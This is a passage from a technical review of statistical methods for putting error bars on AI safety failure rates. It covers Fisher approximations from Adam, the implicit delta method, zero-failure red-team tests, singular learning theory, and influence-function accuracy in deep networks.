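Nothing about training has to change, and the cost is one gradient.

However, ν is on a different scale from F. Adam averages or sums the gradients of a batch of B examples before squaring, while F averages the squares of individual gradients. Near a minimum, individual gradients mostly cancel. If the loss is averaged over the batch, as is usual, ν is about F/B and the estimated variance is B times too large. If the loss is summed, as in Schmitt and colleagues' example code, ν is about B × F and the estimated variance is B times too small. With a batch of 1,024, the standard error is therefore 32 times too large or too small unless the analyst rescales ν.

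Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fishers for Free?* that ν mixes in gradients from earlier weights, since Adam's default setting averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. They tried ν in place of the Fisher diagonal in five kinds of task, including merging models and pruning weights, and it worked about as well. But most of those tasks depend only on the relative sizes of the entries. The exception was a method that stops a network from forgetting old tasks, where the scale matters. On one image benchmark, accuracy was 75% with a rescaled ν and 62% without rescaling. None of the five tasks involved estimating a variance, which also depends on scale.

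Computing the Fisher diagonal took Li and colleagues up to 14 hours, while loading ν took less than a second. Outside evaluators rarely have access to ν, because developers who release model weights seldom release the optimizer's state with them.

### The implicit delta method

Kallus and McInerney (2022), in *The Implicit Delta Method*, avoid Σ altogether. They fit the model once in the usual way and once with a small reward for the metric, so that the second fit maximizes

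Σ log pᵢ(θ) + t u(θ),

where pᵢ(θ) is the probability that the model gives to training example i and t is a small constant. If the metric is u₀ after the first fit and u_t after the second, the variance estimate is (u_t − u₀)/t.

The reward adds a gradient of t∇u, which moves the weights until the gradient of the total loss balances it. Because the total loss has curvature NH, the weights move by tH⁻¹∇u/N from the original fit. The metric therefore rises by t∇uᵀH⁻¹∇u/N, which is t times its delta-method variance. This rise is small when the training data constrain the metric tightly.

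The harm classifier is small enough to check this method against the formula. Adding a reward with t = 1 for the predicted probability of harm in high-scoring messages raises that probability from 80% to 80.61%. The square root of this 0.0061 increase gives a standard error of 7.8 points, close to the formula's 7.9.

Kallus and McInerney prove that the estimate approaches the correct variance as N grows, if the fit is at a stable optimum and the Fisher matrix is invertible. The constant t doesn't have to shrink and can even grow, as long as it grows more slowly than N. One extra fit per metric gives the variances and covariances of several metrics, which an evaluator would need for a composite score. But the result corresponds to H⁻¹/N rather than the sandwich covariance, so it still relies on a correct model.

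Kallus and McInerney tested the method on small networks with 50 hidden units, using average loss on held-out data as the metric. They report good coverage on four classification tasks, and the method ran 18 to 29 times faster than a bootstrap with 50 refits. The measurement is harder with a large model. If the standard error of a failure rate is 1 percentage point, the variance is 0.0001, so with t = 1 the second fit changes the failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points, which randomness in training could easily hide. Setting t to 100 would produce a change of 1 percentage point, and would be reasonable if the model was trained on millions of examples. Continuing from the finished weights, as Kallus and McInerney suggest, avoids a full second training run.

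A developer who used this method on a failure rate would train a slightly more harmful model. A negative t avoids that and gives the same answer to first order. Kallus and McInerney also prove a version for some metrics with kinks, but it doesn't cover the jumps in pass-or-fail labels on greedy responses.

### The gradient of a sampled failure rate

If the model samples its responses instead, the failure rate does have a gradient. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model answers prompt x with response y, and let z(x, y) be 1 if the judge labels the response a failure and 0 otherwise. The failure rate is

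u = E over prompts of Σ_y z(x, y) π(y|x).

Only π depends on the weights. Since ∇π = π∇log π, the gradient is

∇u = E over prompts of Σ_y z(x, y) π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = E[ z(x, y) ∇log π(y|x) ],

where the last average is over prompts and sampled responses. The judge needs no gradient of its own, so it can be a person. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and standard software can differentiate that. Reinforcement learning relies on the same identity, with a reward in place of z, as *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets out.

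To estimate ∇u from n sampled responses, the evaluator averages z∇log π over them:

ĝ = (1/n) Σ zᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ|xᵢ).

Harmless responses contribute nothing, so a test with 24 failures in 400 prompts requires only 24 gradient computations.

If the test finds no failures, every zᵢ is zero, so ĝ and ĝᵀΣĝ are also zero, whatever Σ the evaluator chose. The Wald interval has zero width too, so a report that combined the two would show no uncertainty from either the evaluation or the training data. Tests that find no failures are common in safety work. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that plain sampling typically gives a lower bound of zero on an aligned model's harm probability, because harmful responses are so rare.

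Reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. *Zero Collapse* (2026) describes agents that stop learning because every reward in the batch is zero, and in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), language models get no gradient from problems they never solve. Subtracting a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward, doesn't help here, though it is a common way to reduce noise in that field. With no failures the average is zero, and subtracting any other constant would give a nonzero gradient made entirely of sampling noise.

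A handful of failures isn't enough either. Suppose a single weight controls the log-odds of failure on every prompt, the true failure rate is 1%, and the test has 200 prompts. The estimated standard error is then proportional to the number of failures. It is right when there are two, half the correct size when there is one, and twice the correct size when there are four. In 13% of tests it is zero. Even so, the variance is about 50% too high on average, because squaring ĝ turns its noise into a positive bias:

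E[ĝᵀΣĝ] = ∇uᵀΣ∇u + tr(Σ Cov(ĝ)).

The last term, the trace, sums the noise over all weight directions, so it can be far larger in a big network, where failures on different prompts have quite different gradients. An evaluator can remove the bias by splitting the test into two halves and computing ĝ₁ᵀΣĝ₂, since the noise in the halves is independent. However, the result can be negative, and it is zero if either half has no failures.

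To get more failures, an evaluator can sample from another model π′ that fails more often, such as a copy with weakened refusals, and multiply each term by π(y|x)/π′(y|x). The average is still ∇u, provided that π′ can produce every failure that π can. But the ratio is a product over tokens. If π gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than π′ does, the ratio is about 17,000, so one response could dominate the estimate.

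Alternatively, the evaluator can switch to a metric that measures the probability of one specific harmful text, which Jones and colleagues compute directly in their forecasts of rare failures. The evaluator can compute the gradient of this probability without sampling any failures, but the error bar applies only to that text. If neither option is practical, a report on a test that found no failures should give the exact upper bound for evaluation noise and state that the training-data uncertainty is unknown, rather than zero.

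### Tests on weather forecasts and images

Schmitt and colleagues tested Delta Variances on GraphCast, a neural network that predicts global weather six hours ahead and runs repeatedly to forecast ten days ahead. They retrained a smaller version and a second network of a different design. For each network, they defined 126 quantities (252 in total), such as rainfall, wind-turbine power and peak temperature around six capital cities. Each quantity had about 6,000 held-out cases from 2018 to 2021. They compared Delta Variances with an ensemble of ten separately trained networks and with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network ten times with random parts switched off.

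The ensemble gave the best uncertainty estimates on average. Delta Variances came close and needed the least computation, at one gradient per estimate. The test used a diagonal Fisher matrix that Schmitt and colleagues computed separately, so the results are not direct evidence that the shortcut with Adam's stored values works. They used validation data to choose the damping for each quantity from powers of ten between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁹.

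The scores don't show whether the variances were the right size. Schmitt and colleagues had no true variances to compare with, so they used prediction errors, which also include the unpredictability of the weather. One score was the correlation between uncertainty and error. Another measured how fast the average error fell as they discarded the most uncertain cases. Multiplying every variance by 100 would change neither score. The third score, a likelihood, used a scale factor fitted to validation data, which would correct for the same multiplication. Weather forecasters can fit such a factor to thousands of observed outcomes, but a safety evaluator can't because they have only one model with one failure rate.

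Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap*, compared the delta method with retraining on two small image classifiers. One classified handwritten digits (MNIST) and had 93,322 weights, and the other classified photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and had 122,570. For each classifier, they trained 100 networks on bootstrap resamples of the training data and calculated the standard deviation of the predicted class probabilities for each test image. They then estimated the same standard deviations from a single network with the low-rank delta method.

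The two sets of estimates were closely related, with an R² of 0.94 on the digits and 0.90 on the photographs. But the delta method's estimates were too high on the digits and too low on the photographs, so no single correction would fix both. The method was 4.6 times faster than a 50-network bootstrap on the digits and nearly 6 times faster on the photographs.

Nilsen and colleagues ran the bootstrap with the same initial weights for every network, and again with different ones. The spread was larger with different initial weights, probably because the networks settled in different minima. The delta method leaves out this seed variance. When Nilsen and colleagues repeated the delta method on 16 networks with different initial weights, its agreement with the bootstrap on the photographs varied considerably between networks.

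The conditions were also favorable. Both classifiers were trained with weight decay until the gradient was close to zero. The comparison concerned single images, while a failure rate is an average over prompts. The variance of an average depends on how errors on different prompts are correlated, so an uncertainty estimate can be accurate for each prompt and still be wrong for the average.

### Tests on language models

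*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a safety metric. A reward model scores responses by learned human preferences, and a language model that optimizes the score too hard produces responses that score well but are bad. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a 70-million-parameter reward model and used Laplace-LoRA to estimate the variance of each score. For each of 1,000 prompts, they sampled 12,500 responses from a larger model and selected the one with the highest score after subtracting a multiple of the score's variance or standard deviation.

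Yang and colleagues measured quality with a much larger reward model. Without the penalty, quality began to fall as the number of candidate responses grew, and adding the penalty improved results considerably. The variances were therefore large for at least some of the responses whose scores were suspect. But they tried a range of multipliers, so the absolute size of the variances again didn't matter much, and they didn't check the variances against reward models trained on other data.

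*Forecasting Corpus-Sampling Disagreement in Masked Text Reconstruction* (Krishna, 2026) compares a first-order formula with refits on fresh text. The predictor fills in hidden words using counts of nearby word pairs, with smoothing that pulls its estimates for rarely seen contexts toward overall word frequencies. Each document counts as one observation, just as each attack template does when standard errors are clustered by template. An analyst computing F for a language model should also group the gradients by document.

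All three choices of Σ contain a factor of 1/N, so quadrupling the data should cut the variance by 75%. But in Krishna's experiments, the disagreement between predictors fitted to separate collections fell by only 5% to 40%. More data reduced the noise in the counts, but it also weakened the smoothing, which made the predictor more sensitive to the counts. The formula accounted for smoothing and tracked this slow decline. For small neural language models trained on the same collections, the formula partly identified which inputs were most sensitive to the choice of text, but disagreement fell much faster than it predicted.

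Computing weight uncertainty for larger models is feasible, at least for adapters. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) learns a distribution over adapter weights during training, instead of adding one afterwards, and tests this method on models with up to 30 billion parameters. The tests cover commonsense questions, language modeling and mathematics, and measure whether the model's confidence in its answers matches its accuracy. They don't measure how much a score would change with new training data. The paper leaves instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, the stages that usually shape a model's refusals, to future work.

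No published study appears to have computed a delta-method standard error for a language model's failure rate and compared it with the spread across retrained models. The experiment would be feasible at the fine-tuning stage. Choi and colleagues did 2,124 fine-tuning runs, many times more than the 50 that were enough for Nilsen and colleagues' bootstrap. A research group could fine-tune a small model on 50 resamples of its safety data and red-team every copy with the same prompts. It could then subtract the evaluation noise from the variance of the failure rates and compare the remainder with the delta-method variance estimated from one copy.

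## When asymptotic normality fails for deep networks

Every choice of Σ in the last section relies on asymptotic normality, the property that the error in the trained weights should approach a normal distribution with a known covariance as the training set grows. Statisticians proved this for models that meet certain conditions, and deep networks violate all of them to some degree. Whether that makes an error bar unreliable depends on the metric and on how the developer trained the model.

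The problem affects only uncertainty from training. A Wald interval for a fixed checkpoint is unaffected because its normality comes from sampling prompts, so the weights need not minimize any objective and the Hessian need not be invertible. The same is true of delta-method and influence-function intervals that treat only the evaluation records as random.

### The theorem and its premises

Let θ* be the weights that minimize the expected loss over the whole source of training data, and θ̂ the weights that minimize the average loss on N examples. Write ḡ(θ) for the average gradient over those examples. It is zero at θ̂, and a first-order expansion around θ* gives

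0 = ḡ(θ̂) ≈ ḡ(θ*) + H(θ̂ − θ*), so θ̂ − θ* ≈ −H⁻¹ḡ(θ*).

Since ḡ(θ*) is an average of N independent gradients whose mean is zero, the central limit theorem makes it approximately normal with covariance F/N. Therefore

√N (θ̂ − θ*) → Normal(0, H⁻¹FH⁻¹).

This is the sandwich formula again. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates the weights after each example or small batch. Under suitable conditions, the average of all the weights it visits has the same limiting distribution, a classical result that Zhu, Lou and colleagues (2024) recall in *High Confidence Level Inference is Almost Free using Parallel Stochastic Optimization*.

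The derivation uses four premises:

- One set of weights minimizes the expected loss, and it lies in the interior of the allowed region, so that the gradient there is zero.
- The Hessian and the Fisher information are invertible at that point.
- The optimizer reaches the minimum of the training loss.
- There are far more examples than effective parameters, so that the terms left out of the expansion are small.

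### How deep networks break each premise

Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, changes a network's weights but not the function it computes. These equivalent copies do little harm because they are separate points, and the theorem can describe the neighborhood of each. Continuous families of equivalent weights cause more trouble. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying the weights into the unit by any positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves the function unchanged. The LoRA adapters of the last section have a similar freedom. Their update to a layer is a product BA of two thin matrices, and BM and M⁻¹A give the same product for any invertible matrix M. At rank 8, M has 64 entries, so the weights can move in 64 directions per adapted layer without changing the function.

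The training loss may have no minimum. If a classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up its final layer always lowers the usual loss, so the weights can grow without limit unless weight decay stops them.

Moving along a family of equivalent weights doesn't change the loss, so the Hessian has zero eigenvalues and no inverse. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) show in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the Fisher information of a feedforward ReLU network is singular at all nontrivial weights. Watanabe (2024) writes in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* that the Hessian's rank near the weights that training finds is generally far below the number of weights. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, separates "dead" directions, in which the information vanishes, from "sloppy" ones, in which it is small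 but not zero. The variance is large but defined in a sloppy direction and undefined in a dead one, so an analyst has to treat the two differently. Rounding error makes them hard to tell apart in a large network.

The third premise fails because developers usually stop training when the budget runs out or when performance on held-out data stops improving. Suppose the loss has curvature h in some direction, and plain gradient descent takes t steps of size η from a starting value θ₀. The weight in that direction ends at

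(1 − q)θ̂ + qθ₀, where q = (1 − ηh)^t.

If ηht is 0.1, q is about 0.9, so the weight has covered a tenth of the distance to the minimum. Its spread over different training sets is about a tenth of what the sandwich formula gives, and 90% of its random starting value remains. In such slow directions, the formula overstates training-data uncertainty and leaves out much of the seed variance.

The fourth premise is that N grows while the model stays the same size. Even in linear regression with d normally distributed features, the variance of a coefficient is N/(N − d − 1) times the large-sample formula, so it is about twice as large when d is half of N. A safety fine-tuning run might use 100,000 examples on a model with billions of weights. F is an average of 100,000 outer products, so its rank is at most 100,000, and it contains no information about the vast majority of directions. The effective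 number of parameters is smaller than the number of weights, but it is hard to measure. If a network trained on squared error fits every example exactly, every gradient g_i is zero and the sandwich formula gives a variance of zero, even though another sample would have produced a different model.

### A model whose weights have no unique value

Some of these failures are harmless. Suppose the data follow

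y = abx + noise,

where the noise has standard deviation 1 and the mean of x² is 1. The data can't determine a and b separately, since doubling a and halving b changes nothing. They do determine the product. The least-squares estimate of ab is an ordinary regression slope, so it is approximately normal with variance 1/N.

The gradient of the prediction abx with respect to (a, b) is x times the vector v = (b, a). At the fitted weights, the Hessian of half the average squared error is

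H = vvᵀ, with rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²).

Its determinant is a²b² − (ab)² = 0, so H⁻¹ doesn't exist. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero ones at zero. Here it is vvᵀ/(a² + b²)². The metric u = ab also has gradient v, so its estimated variance is

vᵀH⁺v/N = 1/N,

which is correct whatever the values of a and b.

Damping replaces H with H + λI. The estimated variance becomes

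(1/N) × (a² + b²)/(a² + b² + λ),

which is too small, and the damped sandwich formula multiplies 1/N by the square of that fraction. The size of the error depends on a² + b², which the data don't determine. With 10,000 examples, a fitted product of 0.04 and λ = 0.1, two descriptions of the same function get quite different standard errors:

| Fitted weights | Correct standard error | Pseudo-inverse | Damped inverse Hessian | Damped sandwich |
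|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.2, b = 0.2 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0067 | 0.0044 |
| a = 2, b = 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 |

Using the weight-decay strength as λ does not fix this. A penalty of (λ/2)(a² + b²) selects weights of equal size and shrinks the estimated product by λ, provided the unpenalized product is larger than λ. Subtracting a constant leaves the variance at 1/N. The sandwich formula gives this variance when it uses the full Hessian of the penalized loss, because one of the Hessian's curvature terms cancels λ in the direction of v. Laplace-LoRA instead uses the Fisher information plus λI, which lacks that term, so the standard error is again too small.

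The pseudo-inverse is right only if the metric stays constant along the flat directions, as ab does. Suppose the model has another input that is always zero in training but not in a red team's prompts. The weight on that input doesn't affect the training loss, so the pseudo-inverse gives it no variance, while damping gives it a variance of 1/(Nλ), which the analyst sets by choosing λ. In a training run without weight decay, that weight would stay at its random starting value, so its uncertainty would come entirely from the random seed.

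### A model whose fitted function also misbehaves

Now replace the product with

y = a·tanh(bx) + noise,

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, and suppose the true a is zero. Then b can take any value without changing the function. This happens whenever a network has a hidden unit it doesn't need. Rynkiewicz (2010), in *Asymptotic law of likelihood ratio for multilayer perceptron models*, considers networks with one hidden layer and shows how much depends on the number of units. With the right number, the usual test for comparing models has its standard chi-squared limit. With too many, the Fisher information is singular and the limit changes.

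If the analyst fixed b in advance, a would be the slope of an ordinary regression on tanh(bx), and its estimate would be normal. The estimate divided by its standard error, W(b), is approximately standard normal, and fitting a reduces the total squared error by σ²W(b)², where σ² is the noise variance. When b is free, least squares chooses the b that gives the largest reduction, and so the curve that best matches the noise. Rynkiewicz (2013), in *Asymptotics for regression models under loss of identifiability*, proves that for bounded weights the reduction converges to σ² times the maximum of W² over all the available curves. W at that maximum isn't normal, so the fitted function isn't normal either.

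The effect is moderate with one spare unit. Suppose x is standard normal. The curve is nearly a straight line when b is tiny and nearly a step when b is huge. The values of W for these two shapes have a correlation of √(2/π), or 0.80. Choosing between just these two shapes raises the average reduction from 1 to 1.38 times the noise variance. A 95% interval for a that treats the chosen b as known then misses the true value of zero about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Choosing among all values of b raises both figures further.

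The pseudo-inverse doesn't help because the gradient with respect to b is zero at a = 0, so it discards b and produces the same interval that misses 8% of the time. More spare units give least squares more ways to fit noise. Rynkiewicz cites a result by Fukumizu that, with unbounded weights, the likelihood-ratio statistic can grow at least as fast as log N instead of converging to a fixed distribution.

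True weights near values where the theorem fails can be almost as bad. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (Wei and Lau, 2023) plots the Bayesian posterior, or spread of plausible weights, for the only two weights in this model, a and b. With 5,000 examples, the posterior is still far from normal even when neither true weight is zero. In that case, the theorem's local conditions hold near each of the two equivalent solutions, (a, b) and (−a, −b), so the normal shape should eventually appear with more data.

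### The case from singular learning theory

Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models like these. He calls a model regular for a data source if a single set of weights minimizes the expected loss and the Hessian there is positive definite, and singular otherwise. In a regular model, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centered on the best-fitting weights. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) states that no normal distribution can approximate the likelihood or the posterior of a singular model. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a normal distribution, so Murfet and colleagues argue that both it and any formula that divides by the determinant of the Hessian are inappropriate for neural networks.

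The determinant comes in through volume. Consider the set of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. In a regular model with d weights, the volume of this set is proportional to

ε^(d/2) / √det H.

For y = abx the determinant is zero, so the formula gives an infinite volume. Damping changes the determinant to λ(λ + a² + b²), which again depends on how the weights are scaled. Singular models also have a different exponent for how the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks with the loss tolerance ε. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) compares two losses with two weights each. For w₁² + w₂², the area of weights with loss below ε shrinks in proportion to ε, as the regular formula predicts. For w₁²w₂⁴, it shrinks only as ε^(1/4), so far more of the surrounding weights are nearly optimal.

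This exponent, the real log canonical threshold, replaces d/2 in formulas for comparing models, so twice the exponent acts as the effective number of parameters. For y = abx with a nonzero product ab, the exponent is 1/2, which gives one effective parameter, as expected because only the product affects y. Lau and colleagues estimate a local version of the exponent for a single trained network. They tested their estimator on networks without nonlinearities, with up to 100 million parameters, and also applied it to image models and transformer language models.

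The theory also describes the point estimates that ordinary training produces. Wei and Lau recount that the expected prediction error of maximum likelihood is S/N to leading order, where S is the maximum of a random process like W above. In a regular model, S is d/2. In singular models, S can be much larger than the corresponding coefficient for full Bayesian averaging.

Murfet and colleagues tested several approximations on small networks. They froze the early layers and computed the uncertainty of at most 18 weights in the last two layers. The Laplace approximations had prediction errors at least ten times those of the alternatives. The researchers had expected the Laplace method to be invalid for the last two layers together, whose weights form a product like ab, but valid for the last layer alone. The experiment measured prediction error, not interval coverage, so it is only indirect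 evidence about error bars.

These results show that the usual formulas lack a justification, but not that a particular error bar is badly wrong. The model y = abx is also singular, yet the pseudo-inverse gives exactly the right variance for the product ab. Singular learning theory has demanding conditions too. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) points out that one of them generally fails when a singular model can't reproduce the true distribution exactly, and no language model reproduces the distribution of web text exactly. The theory is also "inherently asymptotic" (*PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, 2026). The theory's main results concern Bayesian posteriors and measures of complexity, so they don't give evaluators a standard error for a failure rate.

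### Inference about the function instead of the weights

Evaluators care about what a model does, so they can ignore uncertainty about its weights that doesn't affect its behavior. *Central limit theorems for stochastic gradient descent with averaging for stable manifolds* (Dereich and Kassing, 2019) proves a theorem along these lines for SGD that converges to some point on a smooth surface of equally good weights. The averaged weights' deviation from the surface is asymptotically normal and shrinks as 1/√N, the same rate as in the regular case. Its covariance inverts the Hessian only in directions perpendicular to the surface, as the pseudo-inverse does for y = abx. Movement along the surface can be larger, but it doesn't affect the loss.

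For a·tanh(bx) with a true a of zero, their theorem gives a more favorable result than least squares does. As a approaches zero, the gradient with respect to b vanishes, so b converges to some value instead of continuing to move toward the one that best fits the noise. If b converges to a nonzero value, the averaged estimate of a is normal given that value, and an interval that treats b as known has the right coverage. This applies to a single pass through fresh data. Many passes through the same data would bring the weights closer to the least-squares fit, where Rynkiewicz's limit applies. Pretraining is closer to a single pass, while fine-tuning on a small safety data set is often closer to many passes.

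Dereich and Kassing assume that SGD converges, that step sizes shrink at a rate the theorem prescribes, and that the loss curves upward in every direction perpendicular to the surface of minima. Language-model training doesn't clearly meet any of these assumptions. Developers typically use Adam rather than SGD, set step sizes by their own planned schedule, and stop before convergence. They also usually release the final weights or an average over a short stretch of training, while the theorem covers an average over nearly the whole run.

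A safety metric must also stay constant along the surface. It does if the flat directions come from exact symmetries, such as rescaling ReLU units. Along other flat directions it may change, because two sets of weights can predict all the training text equally well and still respond differently to a jailbreak. The argument is therefore more convincing for prompts that resemble the training data than for unusual attacks.

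### Intervals for the minimum that training reached

Another response is to drop the assumption of a unique optimum and describe only the minimum that a particular run found. *Online Bootstrap Inference with Nonconvex Stochastic Gradient Descent Estimator* (Zhong, Kuffner and Lahiri, 2023) trains several perturbed copies alongside the main model. The copies see the same examples in the same order, but each multiplies every gradient by its own random weight with mean 1 and variance 1. The spread of the copies, each averaged over its training steps, gives a confidence interval that is valid for whichever local minimum SGD converges to, even if the loss has many.

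The method requires independent data, step sizes that shrink as a power of the step number, and a positive definite Hessian at the minimum. It therefore allows many separate minima but not the continuous families of minima found in ReLU networks and LoRA adapters. Zhong and colleagues' examples include mixture models and penalized logistic regression. Each copy also takes about as much computing time as another training run, so 50 copies would save no computing time over a bootstrap with 50 refits.

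Even a perfect local interval would not account for how the failure rate might differ if another seed led to a different minimum. This is a problem for claims about a training recipe, but not for a decision about a single checkpoint.

### Averages over a run with constant step size

With a constant step size, SGD keeps moving around instead of settling at a minimum. *An Analysis of Constant Step Size SGD in the Non-convex Regime* (Yu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows that this movement can produce normality without a unique minimum or an invertible Hessian. After enough steps, the weights follow a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on where they started, and the average of a metric over the steps is asymptotically normal around the metric's mean under that distribution. A failure rate can serve as the metric because it always lies between 0 and 1.

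One of their conditions, dissipativity, requires the gradient to pull the weights back strongly once they are far from the origin:

θᵀ∇L(θ) ≥ α‖θ‖² − β for some positive constants α and β,

where L is the expected loss. Another is that the gradient grows no faster than linearly with the weights. The model y = abx fails both. If a is huge and b is zero, the left-hand side is zero, so nothing pulls a back. Weight decay supplies the missing pull, but the gradient still grows with the cube of the weights when a and b grow together. Deeper products of weights have gradients that grow faster still, although normalization layers in a transformer limit this for some weights.

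A language model would also have to train until its starting point no longer affected the distribution of its weights, which could mean moving between distant minima many times. Real runs follow one planned schedule, and the step size usually falls toward the end. Even with a long enough run, the result would describe the average failure rate of the checkpoints along the run, not the failure rate of the checkpoint the developer releases. The center of the distribution also isn't necessarily near a minimum. Under their basic conditions, Yu and colleagues can bound the gap between the metric's mean and its value at a minimum only by a constant that doesn't shrink with the step size. They need further assumptions about the loss to control this gap.

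### Very wide networks as linear models

The last argument is that a sufficiently wide network behaves almost like a linear regression. Take a network with m hidden units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵢφ(bᵢx),

where φ is a smooth nonlinear function and the weights start at random values of about size 1. The gradient for each weight is of order 1/√m. To change the output by 1, the weights can each move by about 1/√m, because m contributions of size 1/m add up to 1. Such small moves also change the gradients by only a fraction of about 1/√m. As m grows, the gradients stay nearly constant during training, so

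f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀).

This is a linear regression with the initial gradients as its features. There are more weights than examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data equally well, but gradient descent from θ₀ with squared error leads to a single set of predictions. Those predictions are linear in the training labels, so they are normally distributed if the label noise is. The initial function f(x; θ₀) is also approximately normal over random seeds, so the theory can describe seed variance too. A correction method based on this theory estimates variation between runs from very little extra training.

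The argument for the linear approximation assumes that the width m grows while the data set and depth stay fixed, that the network uses the 1/√m scaling, and that training steps are small. With 4,096 units, each weight would move by about 1.6% of its typical size. The approximation keeps the internal features fixed, so it doesn't describe language model pretraining, which turns random features into useful ones. It is more likely to suit fine-tuning, which starts from useful features and often changes the weights only a little.

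Even when a network's outputs are nearly linear in its weights, its failure rate may not be, because small changes in token probabilities compound over a long response. A developer can test the linear approximation by fine-tuning a small model, building its linear version from the gradients at the starting weights, and comparing their failure rates on the same red-teaming prompts.

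## What influence functions measure in a deep network

An evaluator can measure how wrong the influence formula is for a real network by retraining, but can't derive this from the theory in the last section. The formula predicts that removing training example i changes a metric by −I_i/N, so a researcher can remove the example, retrain the model and compare the actual change with the prediction. In tests since 2017, the correlation between predicted and actual changes has ranged from below zero to 0.99, depending largely on how the researchers retrained the model.

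### Early tests, 2017 to 2023

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the method from statistics to deep learning. They solved for the single vector H⁻¹∇u with Hessian-vector products, which avoid inverting the Hessian. Each product takes about as long to compute as a gradient. The dot product of H⁻¹∇u with each training example's gradient then gives that example's influence.

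Koh and Liang (2017) tested influence functions on a network with 2,616 weights, trained to classify handwritten digits on a tenth of the MNIST data set. After 500,000 steps the network had not converged and its Hessian had negative eigenvalues, so they added a damping constant of 0.01. For one misclassified test image, they took the 100 training images with the largest predicted influence, removed them one at a time, and retrained for 30,000 steps after each removal. The predicted and actual changes in loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86. The test was fairly easy, since retraining started from the trained weights instead of random ones, and they tested only the images with the largest predicted effects.

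Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested more networks, again retraining from the trained weights. They started with Iris, a data set of 150 flowers, using networks small enough that they could compute the exact Hessian. The Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the hidden layer grew from 8 units to 50, and also fell as they added layers.

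For the MNIST test image with the highest loss, the Pearson correlation was 0.95 for Koh and Liang's small network but 0.24 for ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. With the small network, predictions were much worse for training images of low influence than for the most influential ones. Weight decay did not always help. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, one 13-layer network had a correlation of 0.67 with weight decay and 0.79 without it.

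On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, correlations were below 0.15, but retraining was a poor standard of comparison there. When Basu and colleagues trained for two more epochs without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.68, a change that could easily hide the effect of removing one training image.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times with different initial weights in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth. However, they computed influences for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers fixed, the training loss of an ordinary classifier is convex, so depth was less likely to make the influence estimates worse. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, only their smallest network had a significant correlation.

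Epifano and colleagues' criticisms of the tests are more persuasive. In two of their experiments the Spearman correlation was about 0.85, but in one of these the predicted changes were far from the actual ones. The test loss also jumped during retraining on MNIST, which suggests the weights had left the minimum where they started. They concluded that the tests were flawed and that the accuracy of influence functions was therefore still unknown.

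### A local adjustment of the current weights

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, looked for a quantity that the formula does approximate well. Let θ_s be the weights when training stopped, k the removed example and λ the damping constant. The proximal Bregman response is the set of weights θ that minimizes

(1/N) Σ D_i(θ, θ_s) − (1/N) ℓ_k(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ_s‖².

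D_i is a Bregman divergence that measures how far the new output on example i is from the current output. It equals the loss at the new output minus a linear extrapolation of the loss from the current output. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. The first term keeps the model's predictions close to their current values, the second raises the loss on the removed example, and the third keeps the weights close to θ_s. Without the second term, θ_s would already be the minimum, even if training stopped early.

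A one-weight model shows how influence functions differ from retraining. Suppose the weight θ estimates an average severity score from 100 human ratings, with loss ½(θ − t)² for a rating of t. The ratings average 3, but training started with θ at 0 and stopped early, when θ was 2. An analyst then removes a rating of 5.

| Calculation | Change in the weight |
|---|---|
| Influence formula | −0.030 |
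| Proximal Bregman response, without damping | −0.030 |
| Same training run from 0, on the average loss of the other 99 ratings | −0.013 |
| Training continued from 2 until convergence, without the rating | +0.980 |

Nearly all of the last change comes from the extra training. The formula matches the local adjustment but predicts more than twice the change that repeating the original run would produce.

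Bae and colleagues split the difference between the formula and retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between retraining from the original initial weights and retraining from the trained ones, which can lead to different minima.
2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which holds the weights near θ_s.
3. The non-convergence gap is the effect of extra training on a model that had not finished.
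4. The linearization error comes from replacing the response with its first-order approximation.
5. The solver error comes from computing H⁻¹∇u only approximately.

They measured each part by removing 20 random examples, one at a time, from the training data of models ranging from logistic regression to a two-layer transformer. The first three parts were the largest in the neural networks, and the last two were at least ten times smaller in most of them. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for the transformer. Wider networks had smaller linearization errors, and stronger weight decay reduced all five parts. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but increased the proximity gap.

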